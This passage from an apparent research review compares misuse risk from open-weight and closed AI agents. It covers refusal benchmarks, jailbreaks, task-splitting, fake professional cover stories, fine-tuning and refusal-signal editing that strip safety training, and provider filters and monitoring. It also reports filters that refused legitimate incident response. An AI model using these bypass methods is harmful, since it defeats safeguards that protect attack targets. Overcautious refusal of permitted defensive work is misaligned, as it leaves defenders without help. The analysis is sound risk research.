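Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused and replaced each instruction with a list of small steps that another model had produced from it, as happens when several agents share a job. When the researchers repeated the original instructions, Sonnet's harm rate was 27.9% rather than zero because its refusals vary from run to run. With the lists, the rate was 79.1%. An attacker could write such a list by hand, so splitting a task can work within a single closed model as well as between a closed model and an open one.

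Results for newer closed agents look quite different. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 scenarios for *SEAM* in which no single screen reveals the danger. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, and the client's record shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A careful assistant would connect the two facts and either stop to ask or choose a cooler session.

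The main result Zhou and colleagues report is that open-weight and "flagship" agents carried out the harm in up to 92% of runs. The "flagship" agents are Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi-K3 and two builds of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all from Chinese developers and all run through an API. At least one of these, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has open weights. The 92% figure does not cover the leading closed models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are in a separate "proprietary" group and carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% to 91.6% for all the other agents.

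Part of that caution was a failure to finish tasks. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-6.1 Sol did harm in 0.2% of runs but finished only 24.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks, mostly because it ran out of steps. Opus 5 finished between 41.8% and 65.5%, depending on the setting, while the general-purpose open-weight and "flagship" agents finished over 90%. But some agents did little harm while finishing most of the harmless tasks. At its low setting, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 83.6% of them and did harm in 3.6% of runs, and Opus 5.5 finished 78.4% and did no harm.

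The user in SEAM means well, so the test measures how careful an agent is more than how well it resists misuse. An agent that notices a hot tub is too warm might still help someone who lies about being a penetration tester. But the results are evidence against generalising from OS-BLIND to all closed agents. The Claude models in OS-BLIND are older, and closed products' attention to unstated harm is evidently not always weak.

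### Exploits, and who does the refusing

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of open and closed models on a dangerous skill. It splits each of 430 tasks based on known software flaws into three requests. In the first, the agent has to find and explain a flaw. In the second, it has to write a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. In the third, it has to write an exploit that does something an attacker wants, such as running code on someone else's server. Each request starts afresh, so a refusal at one stage does not affect the next.

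Proofs of concept vary in how close they are to a working attack, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those needing less further work. A rating of 1 means that the code only triggers the bug, for instance by crashing the program. A rating of 4 means that it already achieves the attacker's goal, or would with trivial changes. Saebo and colleagues count proofs of concept rated 3 or 4 as risky, along with all exploits. To check this cut-off, they gave two open models a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With a proof of concept rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without it.

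Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed 21.6% and 41.4% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check automatically. The three open-weight models tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, completed between 59.3% and 63.6%. Across all 1,290 requests, none of the three refused more than ten times.

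Among the five strict models, the premise fails completely for exploit writing. But of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, only 28 came from the model itself. The other 5,586 came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model, so almost everything that looks like r in this test belongs under d in the illustration.

The filters also make it hard to tell what the models would have done without them. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were nearly all immediate, so the model rarely had a chance to accept or decline. The evidence is clearer for Opus 4.8, whose refusals all came from the provider's filter, after the agent had used about 247,000 tokens on average. The model was working on the request until the filter stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left working attack code or a working proof of concept in its folder before the refusal.

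Nearly all of Opus 5.5's recorded refusals were cases in which the service passed the request to an older model, Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues counted each of these as a refusal and ended the run, but a real user would have continued with Opus 5. The study therefore shows that users could not get exploits from Opus 5.5, but not whether they could have gotten them from Opus 5 through the same service.

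Strictness also hindered defenders. The five models that refused every risky request turned down between 28% and 62% of the safe ones too, including every low-risk proof of concept. Saebo and colleagues mention a real case from July 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Closed agents refused to help with important defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

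Filters can change quickly and attackers can probe them, so finding no failures when each request is tried only once does not prove that the filters are reliable. Government testers and SaferAI have examined deployed products more directly. Among the models that Saebo and colleagues tested with different cover stories, GPT-5.6 Terra was the easiest to persuade. When the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment, its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8% on a sample of 50 tasks. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request.

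### Why the same agent can look strict and permissive

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.5% on AgentHarm tasks but never refused to probe a real hospital or government website when the prompt sounded professional. Both results can be accurate because trained refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. An order for a fake passport is openly criminal, whereas a request for a security test within an agreed scope sounds like legitimate work, and the agent can't check whether the site's owner has agreed to it.

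The timing of refusals makes this worse. Ding and colleagues found that when the Claude 4.5 models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. Once they had started a task, they rarely reconsidered as evidence of harm built up. In overtly malicious tasks, that evidence is present at the start, when these agents were most likely to refuse, but in dual-use tasks it often appears later or not at all.

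*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents reconsider during long conversations. A simulated user adapts to the agent's replies over many turns, for example by claiming that a manager has approved the request. The preliminary results vary widely among closed models and among open ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused most AgentHarm tasks, was one of the more permissive agents in this test. Some failures came only after several safe steps.

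Some of the permissiveness is also deliberate, or at least hard to avoid. A developer that trained its agent to refuse every penetration test would lose the customers who run them for a living. Even specialists disagree about what counts as risky. When two of the experts in CyberDualEval rated the same proof of concept, they gave it the same score only 52.5% of the time and disagreed about whether it was risky 17.6% of the time. So compliance with a dual-use request is weaker evidence of a safety failure than compliance with a request for a fake passport, though it can be just as useful to an attacker.

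The pattern has exceptions. The five strict models in CyberDualEval refused dual-use requests that were nearly harmless, because their providers' filters responded to the subject rather than the user's apparent intent. A provider can make a closed service strict on hacking without changing how the model behaves on anything else, so strictness on hacking is weak evidence of strictness on fraud or harassment.

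### Which closed agent is the baseline?

Attackers can choose which closed agent to use, so an average over agents would be a poor baseline. If attackers know of one capable agent that complies, refusals by the others offer very little protection. This favours the view that open weights add little risk, since that view requires only one closed agent that is available, good enough at the task and known to comply.

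In the exploit results, the estimated added risk of an open model depends heavily on which closed model it is compared with. If attackers made 1,000 attempts at the risky tasks in CyberDualEval, and attempts succeeded at the rates Saebo and colleagues measured, the open-weight models would complete about 590 to 640 and GPT-5.6 Terra would complete 414. Switching from Terra to an open model would therefore give attackers roughly 180 to 220 more completed tasks. Switching from GPT-6.1 Sol, which completes none, would give them about 600 more, around three times as many, with the same open models.

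On openly malicious tasks, a jailbreak can change which model does more harm. Gemini 3 Flash did more harm than DeepSeek 3.2 when the user asked plainly, which would suggest that releasing DeepSeek's weights adds little risk. With the simple jailbreak, DeepSeek scored 85.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 55.9%. The jailbreak comparison is more relevant to a release, because people who download a model can remove its refusals entirely.

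The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise than the argument's original one, namely that some closed agents complete some harmful tasks, at rates that depend on the model, the wording and the provider's filters. Anyone who uses this premise to justify a release has to specify the closed agent, its version and filters, and the task it complied with. Opus 4.5's compliance with requests to probe a hospital website may be a reasonable baseline for an open model that finds common web flaws, but not for one that writes exploits. Its record on fake passports would weigh against a release.

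## What a hosted service adds to refusal

A refusal rate measures only how the model responds to requests that reach it. Someone who wants to misuse a hosted agent also has to get an account, get past the provider's filters and keep the account long enough to finish the task. In the earlier illustration, most of these protections are counted in d, the share of otherwise successful attempts that the provider stops.

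The protections come from hosting, not from keeping the weights secret. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that Z.ai can guard its own hosted version of GLM-5.2. But an attacker can avoid that version by running the weights elsewhere.

### Access checks

Providers can turn some people away before they send a request. They can block whole countries, ask for a phone number, or restrict a model to vetted customers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, describes how the company took the strictest of these measures with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Anthropic first gave it only to trusted defenders.

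Checks on ordinary accounts are much easier to get around. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives many examples from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Iranian propagandists got around Anthropic's block on their country by registering through VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Other attackers stole API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the service. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Checking the account holder's identity does not help here, because the account belongs to a real customer.

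Providers also cannot always verify what they need to know about their users. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1. The models returned with extra safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The episode exposed a weak access check, but it also showed that a provider can withdraw a hosted model from all users and restore it with more restrictions.

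Access checks therefore mostly stop people who are unwilling or unable to steal a key or fake a location. This group probably includes many amateurs, and an open release may increase the risk from amateurs the most.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

In a description of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which are separate AI systems, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
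|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until it can better limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

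Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. It lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, a policy it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5's classifiers should block even the professional-sounding penetration tests that most agents accepted from Jones, Dziemian and colleagues.

Classifiers cover only the subjects their developers chose. These don't cover fraud that involves no malware, for instance, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some other subjects. Users can also get around them by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts.

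The categories also depend on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but to let it find flaws that many of them can, since defenders benefit. This applies marginal-risk reasoning to a closed model. The earlier illustration holds d fixed when an open model comes out, but this rule could change d. If the open model makes a skill widely available, a provider following the rule may stop blocking that skill, so the release could also weaken the closed service's safeguards.

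### The same models with and without filters

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, compared downloaded weights with services that have safeguards in July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6.

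CAISI first gave 30 malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. Each request was a single message that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the subjects included planning an attack, writing an exploit, sabotage and getting past common defences. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with only a small percentage of requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

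In the agentic test, by contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks. CAISI took the tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark built on real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request is not overtly malicious.

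CAISI scored this test by the average number of messages an agent completed, up to 300, before the model refused or the service blocked it. For a long task, this is more informative than a refusal rate, which would count a block at the fifth message the same as one at the 250th. A late block may come after the attacker has something useful, as it did in a few of Saebo and colleagues' runs.

The closed models in these tests, three versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, ran with the same system-level safeguards that the public gets. GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers with no added safeguards, as it would for someone who had downloaded it. The tests therefore compare two setups that an attacker could actually use. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own service.

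For its capability scores, however, CAISI used versions of the closed models with the system-level safeguards turned off. On ExploitBench, agents earn credit for stages of an exploit, from crashing the program to running code of their choice. Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. Ordinary customers cannot use the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that earned those scores, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.2 at its full measured capability. The scores therefore do not show that closed agents already give attackers nearly twice as much help as GLM-5.2 does.

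Beyond hacking, GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the closed US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI graded whether models complied and how detailed their answers were, not whether the answers were correct, so this result is weak evidence of how much the answers would help someone.

SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, which, according to The Next Web, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests. The most likely explanation for the difference is that CAISI's 30 requests stated a bad purpose and SaferAI's tasks did not, since CAISI itself found no refusals on the exploit tasks.

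Opus 4.7 has no score because it would not complete the benchmark. An attacker who used the same prompts would therefore have got little out of it, but full cooperation from GLM-5.2. Since that attacker could do little harm with the closed agent, nearly all the harm they could do with the open weights counts as added risk. The missing score does not show what Opus 4.7 could do after a successful jailbreak, which makes the two models' capabilities hard to compare.

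### Safeguards that fail under testing

Other closed services have done much worse. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Fable 5 scored 98.01 on a security leaderboard from the vendor F5 Labs, while Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, the lowest on the board. Grok 4.3, an earlier release, had scored 70.28. Grok 4.5 was more capable but less secure, so users of a hosted service cannot assume that its safeguards will improve as its models become more capable.

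Anthropic's results are better, but Anthropic itself reported most of them. It says that outside groups, the US and UK governments and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. In that study, however, Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own. A model with no known universal jailbreak can still have narrower weaknesses, and an attacker may need only one that works for a particular attack.

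When testers find a jailbreak, the provider of a closed model can change the filters for every user. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks for this purpose. A low d measured in a test may therefore be temporary. But one company's fix does not stop attackers who switch to another company's model.

### Monitoring across sessions

Monitoring checks for patterns across many requests, including those the filters let through, so it can catch a campaign whose individual steps all looked acceptable.

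The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

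On a benchmark, the campaign would count as a complete failure of refusal, and it supports the premise that closed agents do serious harm in practice. But Anthropic could see the campaign in its own records and end it. If the group had run an open-weight agent on its own computers, no provider would have had records to check, and discovery would have depended on the victims.

A provider can sometimes see an operation earlier than anyone else. Social media companies usually notice a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see the operator choosing targets and writing the material. But Anthropic can't see what happens to the content after it leaves Claude. It also missed at least one operation until it got a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group. In that case, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was using Claude to produce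 propaganda that aired daily on a local radio station.

Attackers who divide their work among providers are harder to monitor. The French-speaking hacktivist had agents check findings from several AI models, so each provider may have seen only part of the campaign.

### Bans and reports to the authorities

Banning an account stops its user only until they get another. One operator in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing fake news in Bengali. Anthropic expected the operator to come back after the ban, so it built detectors for the operation's typical behaviour instead of relying on a list of accounts.

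How much a ban disrupts a user depends on how much of the work was stored with the provider. A Chinese-speaking espionage group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions in files between sessions. With files like these, a banned user could continue from a new account or move the work to a different model. An open-weight model is an obvious choice, so bans are less effective once one comparable to the hosted model exists, although switching still takes time and effort.

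Rein reporting misuse to the authorities can help when a ban is not enough. Anthropic says it alerted government agencies, other companies and victims after it banned accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. It also published internet addresses and fake websites linked to the operations it found, so that other companies can search their own systems for them. A victim who learns of a break-in can replace stolen passwords, but a report cannot retrieve data that criminals have already copied. Police may also be unable to arrest people who work for a foreign state.

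The prospect of being reported may also deter some people from using a hosted service at all, which is the effect behind E in the illustration. Anthropic's cases cannot show how many people are deterred, because those people do not appear in its records.

### How much damage came first

Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" each operation in its September 2026 report, but several had already done great damage:

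| Attackers | What they had obtained |
|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 300,000 national identity records and data on over half a million companies from one government authority, and emails from at least eight organisations |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company |
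| Chinese-speaking group with student members | Student data from an education company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

The attacks were fast compared with the provider's response. ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, an attacker used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. If monitoring takes weeks, it cannot protect the first victims of an attack that takes hours, so its main benefit is to limit the number of later victims.

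The record on propaganda looks better. Anthropic shut down several influence operations before they built an audience. One network, traced to a French advertising agency, had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which attracted little visible attention. But influence operations often fail to reach real readers anyway, so the bans don't fully explain the small audiences.

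Claude also didn't cause all of the damage in the table. The attackers relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and some would have broken in without AI. Anthropic judges that AI made their work faster and let very small groups do what had taken teams of skilled people, but it doesn't estimate how much of the data would have been safe without AI.

A more basic problem is that these are only the operations Anthropic found. It selected the most notable ones and says they are not typical of misuse. Nobody knows how many others it missed, and monitoring did nothing to stop those. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the reported misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the lack of cyberattacks using these models. That may be right, but Fable 5 was available for only the last part of the period, and Anthropic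 would also have reported no attacks if it had failed to detect them.

Whether an open release adds risk can depend on the missing number. Leaving classifiers aside, d is roughly the share of harmful operations that a provider detects times the share of harm it prevents in those. If the provider detects half of the operations and prevents 60% of the harm in each, d is 0.3. For an agent that never refuses, with the other values from the earlier table, harm through the closed service is then 350 completed tasks and the marginal risk of an open release is 15. If the provider detects only a third of the operations, d is 0.2 and the marginal risk is zero. Anthropic's cases are compatible with either figure, and with much higher ones.

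The misuse reports show that provider oversight doesn't make closed agents safe, given how much the attackers stole. They also show that oversight sometimes works after refusal has failed, which a benchmark of refusals would miss. But the reports don't establish the average effect of that oversight, and the argument that releasing open weights adds little risk holds only if that effect is small.

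### Filters that turned away defenders

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an accidental cyberattack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

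The security team wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

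Log analysis and incident response are on Anthropic's list of benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, so this was a false alarm by the company's own standard. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, reports a similar case in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused another team's security requests.

These refusals are a drawback of a high d, which an open-weight model can partly offset. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than the organisations they attack. He says a hospital, for example, cannot change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

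Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. That advice assumes that somebody has released such a model. GLM-5.2 was useful to the security team because it handled attack code without refusing, and CAISI had found that it did not refuse to write exploits either.

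A provider could avoid this trade-off by giving verified defenders a less restricted service. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. Access checks would need to be much more reliable than those that people have already bypassed with stolen API keys and foreign phone numbers.

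## How removable safety training changes the comparison

Users of a hosted agent can sometimes get around its refusals with prompts, but they usually can't change the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, and for all but the largest models, removing the refusals takes little skill or computing power. A comparison between open and closed agents therefore has to specify whether it uses the open model as released or as an attacker would modify it.

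### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Its developer later trains it to refuse some requests, using much less training. The model learns to decline a question about making a pathogen more contagious, but most of its knowledge of pathogens stays in the weights. An attacker therefore only has to undo the refusal training to get an answer.

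One way to remove safety training is to fine-tune the model on examples in which an assistant complies. Refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a response, so a small change can be enough. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that whenever an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B refused a harmful web task, its response began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning on ordinary web tasks, the agent was much more likely to begin with words that start the task. When the researchers put "I can't" at the start of every response, the agent refused all the harmful tasks, but it also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones.

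Another way is to suppress the internal signal behind refusal, which Gupta and colleagues found was already weaker in most models once they had tools. Someone who has the weights can edit them, without any training, so that the model can no longer produce the signal.

Most attackers don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because others have done it for them. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The largest models are harder to misuse, since running and fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

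### Which version to compare

An open model's refusal rate as shipped applies only to careless use, such as a harmful request made on impulse by someone who gives up when the model declines. The earlier illustration set that rate to zero because someone determined to misuse the model can remove its safety training.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after fine-tuning, and a closed model by how the service behaves with its safeguards running. These are the two things an attacker can actually use, so the comparison is fair even though it sets the open model's worst case against the closed model's normal operation. It would be unfair only if testers modified the open model but didn't try to jailbreak the closed one. An attacker willing to seek out modified weights will also try jailbreaks, so tests of the closed model have to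 include them.

Few published tests make this comparison in full, although OpenAI did test a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for misuse before releasing the model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, so the model's refusal of most openly malicious requests is weak evidence of what a modified copy would do.

### How much capability the refusals were hiding

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI measured open models before and after removing their safeguards. They tested the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

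The researchers estimated dangerous capability by multiplying two scores. The first is compliance, the share of dangerous questions a model answers instead of refusing. A language model wrote these questions, 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. The second score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts, which models have little reason to refuse. The researchers also counted the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, even if the model would have declined to reply, so refusals could not lower this score.

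The table gives the biology results before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The last column is the product of the two scores.

| Model | Compliance | Accuracy | Estimated dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% → 51% | 51% → 45% | 0.38 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% → 98% | 75% → 75% | 0.32 → 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21% → 92% | 84% → 84% | 0.18 → 0.77 |
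| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% → 58% | 57% → 57% | 0.01 → 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 73% | 73% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% → 78% | 82% → 82% | 0.15 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3% → 80% | 85% → 85% | 0.03 → 0.68 |

As released, the 405B model looks about as safe as the 1B model. After fine-tuning, its estimated dangerous capability is twice that of the 1B model, because it knows more and answers more of the dangerous questions. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy except in the smallest Qwen model, so the safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

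Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between the shipped and modified versions widens as models get larger. That is broadly right, but the gap also depends on how much the shipped model refuses. Llama-3.3-70B knew more than the 8B model but gained slightly less from modification because it had refused less to begin with. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered most of the dangerous questions as shipped, and fine-tuning only made it worse at answering.

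Suppressing the refusal signal worked better than fine-tuning. It raised compliance with the biology questions to at least 98% in every model from 7B to 72B and barely affected the quality of answers to trivia questions. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the quality of trivia answers from 80% to 58% in the 1B Llama model, but only from 97% to 92% in the 405B one. The researchers could not get the suppression method to work on the smallest Qwen model or the 405B Llama.

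The product is only a rough proxy, and it may be too high because a model that knows harmless facts about viruses may still give bad advice on making a weapon. The toolkit tests answers to single questions, so it doesn't show whether a modified model could carry out a long task as an agent.

A larger study suggests that the weakness is general. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It counted only modified versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. Tampering could still raise every model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

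The limit on lost ability matters when interpreting harmfulness scores because an attacker who removes refusals clumsily can end up with a model that agrees to everything but is useful for very little. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score after full fine-tuning got only 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%.

### Agents with their safeguards removed

There is less evidence on agents. The most direct comparison is *Actions speak louder than words* (Barbero Castejon and Vecina Tebar, 2025), a preliminary study from an Apart Research hackathon in November 2025. It tested five open-weight models, each in its original form and in a modified version that others had already published. The study used 125 scenarios with harmful goals and simulated tools: 43 in cybersecurity, 35 in bioengineering and 47 in "decision-making", which included requests involving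 violence or suicide.

After modification, the share of scenarios in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called a potentially harmful tool rose from 1% to 94% in decision-making, from 55% to 87% in cybersecurity and from 0% to 68% in bioengineering. The Qwen and Mistral models showed no significant change in any domain. They had already called such tools in most scenarios before anyone modified them, with rates of roughly 84% to 100% in bioengineering. MiroThinker-8B changed significantly only in bioengineering, where its rate rose from 12% to 44%.

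The study shows that modified agents start harmful tasks more often, but not how many they would finish. It counted a run as harmful if the agent called at least one tool that wasn't neutral, even if the call didn't bring it closer to the goal. It also didn't test how the modifications affected the models' general abilities.

### Removal matters in proportion to refusal

Both studies fit the rule that removing refusals matters more for an agent that refuses more often. In the terms of the earlier illustration, an open agent completes (1 − r)s of harmful attempts as shipped and s without refusals. This assumes that the modification leaves its abilities intact and that the refused tasks are no harder than the others. Removal therefore adds rs, so completed harmful attempts increase tenfold for an agent that refuses 90% of attempts and don't increase for one that refuses none.

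On exploit writing, the open-weight models in CyberDualEval almost never refused, and GLM-5.2 did not refuse CAISI's exploit tasks either. With so little refusal to remove, tests of the shipped models already show roughly what a determined attacker would get. This answers one objection to the view that open release adds little risk on such tasks, namely that a modified copy would be far more dangerous than the one tested. The release adds little if a closed agent does equally well on the same tasks and its provider doesn't step in. However, the open models in CyberDualEval still completed more of the risky requests than any of the closed services.

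On openly malicious tasks, though, removing safety training can reverse the comparison. Llama 3.1 405B refused most of the tasks on the Princeton leaderboard, and its harm score was lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.6%, so the open model appeared to add no risk. If it did as well on the refused tasks as on the ones it accepted, a copy without refusals would score about 38%, more than three times Claude's score. A jailbreak might raise Claude's score too, but the attacker would have to find one that works and that the provider hasn't blocked.

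The jailbreak results for DeepSeek 3.2 offer a rough check on the rule. Based on the model's results without a jailbreak, the rule predicts a score of about 74% once refusals are removed. The model scored 85.3% with the jailbreak that eliminated its refusals. The jailbreak probably also stopped the model from leaving out harmful steps without saying so, and such omissions aren't counted as refusals.

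The more often an open model refuses as shipped, the less its refusal rate reveals about determined misuse. A developer who reports that an open model refuses as often as a leading closed one has shown that the two are similar for casual users. Attackers can remove the open model's safety training, but they may not be able to get past the closed model's refusals.

### Fine-tuning through a closed service

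Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models, which can weaken their refusal too. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on harmless coding tasks and tested them on harmful ones. Gemini completed 77.8% of the harmful tasks, up from 50.2%, and its refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%. GPT-4o mini completed 42.0%, up from 30.1%.

Lost refusals explain only part of the increase. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by just three percentage points, while its success on a benchmark of harmless tasks rose from 41% to 70%. In a separate test of web tasks, the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B refused more often after fine-tuning, yet it completed 57% of harmful tasks, up from 14%. The training had made these agents better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones. In the illustration's terms, r fell, but s also rose.

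Fine-tuning of closed models still somewhat strengthens the case that releasing open weights adds little risk. If customers can easily get a fine-tuned Gemini that rarely refuses, the baseline should include that version as well as the standard one. Screening the training data for harmful content would not have caught this case, because the data was harmless. Hossain and colleagues also describe attacks that hide harmful examples among ordinary ones to get past a provider's checks.

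But the provider can still test the fine-tuned model before making it available, keep classifiers running on the answers, or close the customer's account. Hahm and colleagues also found that adding short, automatically selected phrases restored many refusals with little loss of performance on harmless tasks. A provider can add such phrases for every customer, but someone running a downloaded model can leave them out. So fine-tuning a closed model may bring r close to zero, but unlike downloading, it doesn't bring d to zero.

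### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

One recent result seems to contradict the evidence that safety training is fragile. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four small open-weight models to act more safely as agents, then trained them to be more helpful, and found that 84% of the safety gain remained. The calculation uses S, the average safety score after a given kind of training:

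persistence = (S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful)

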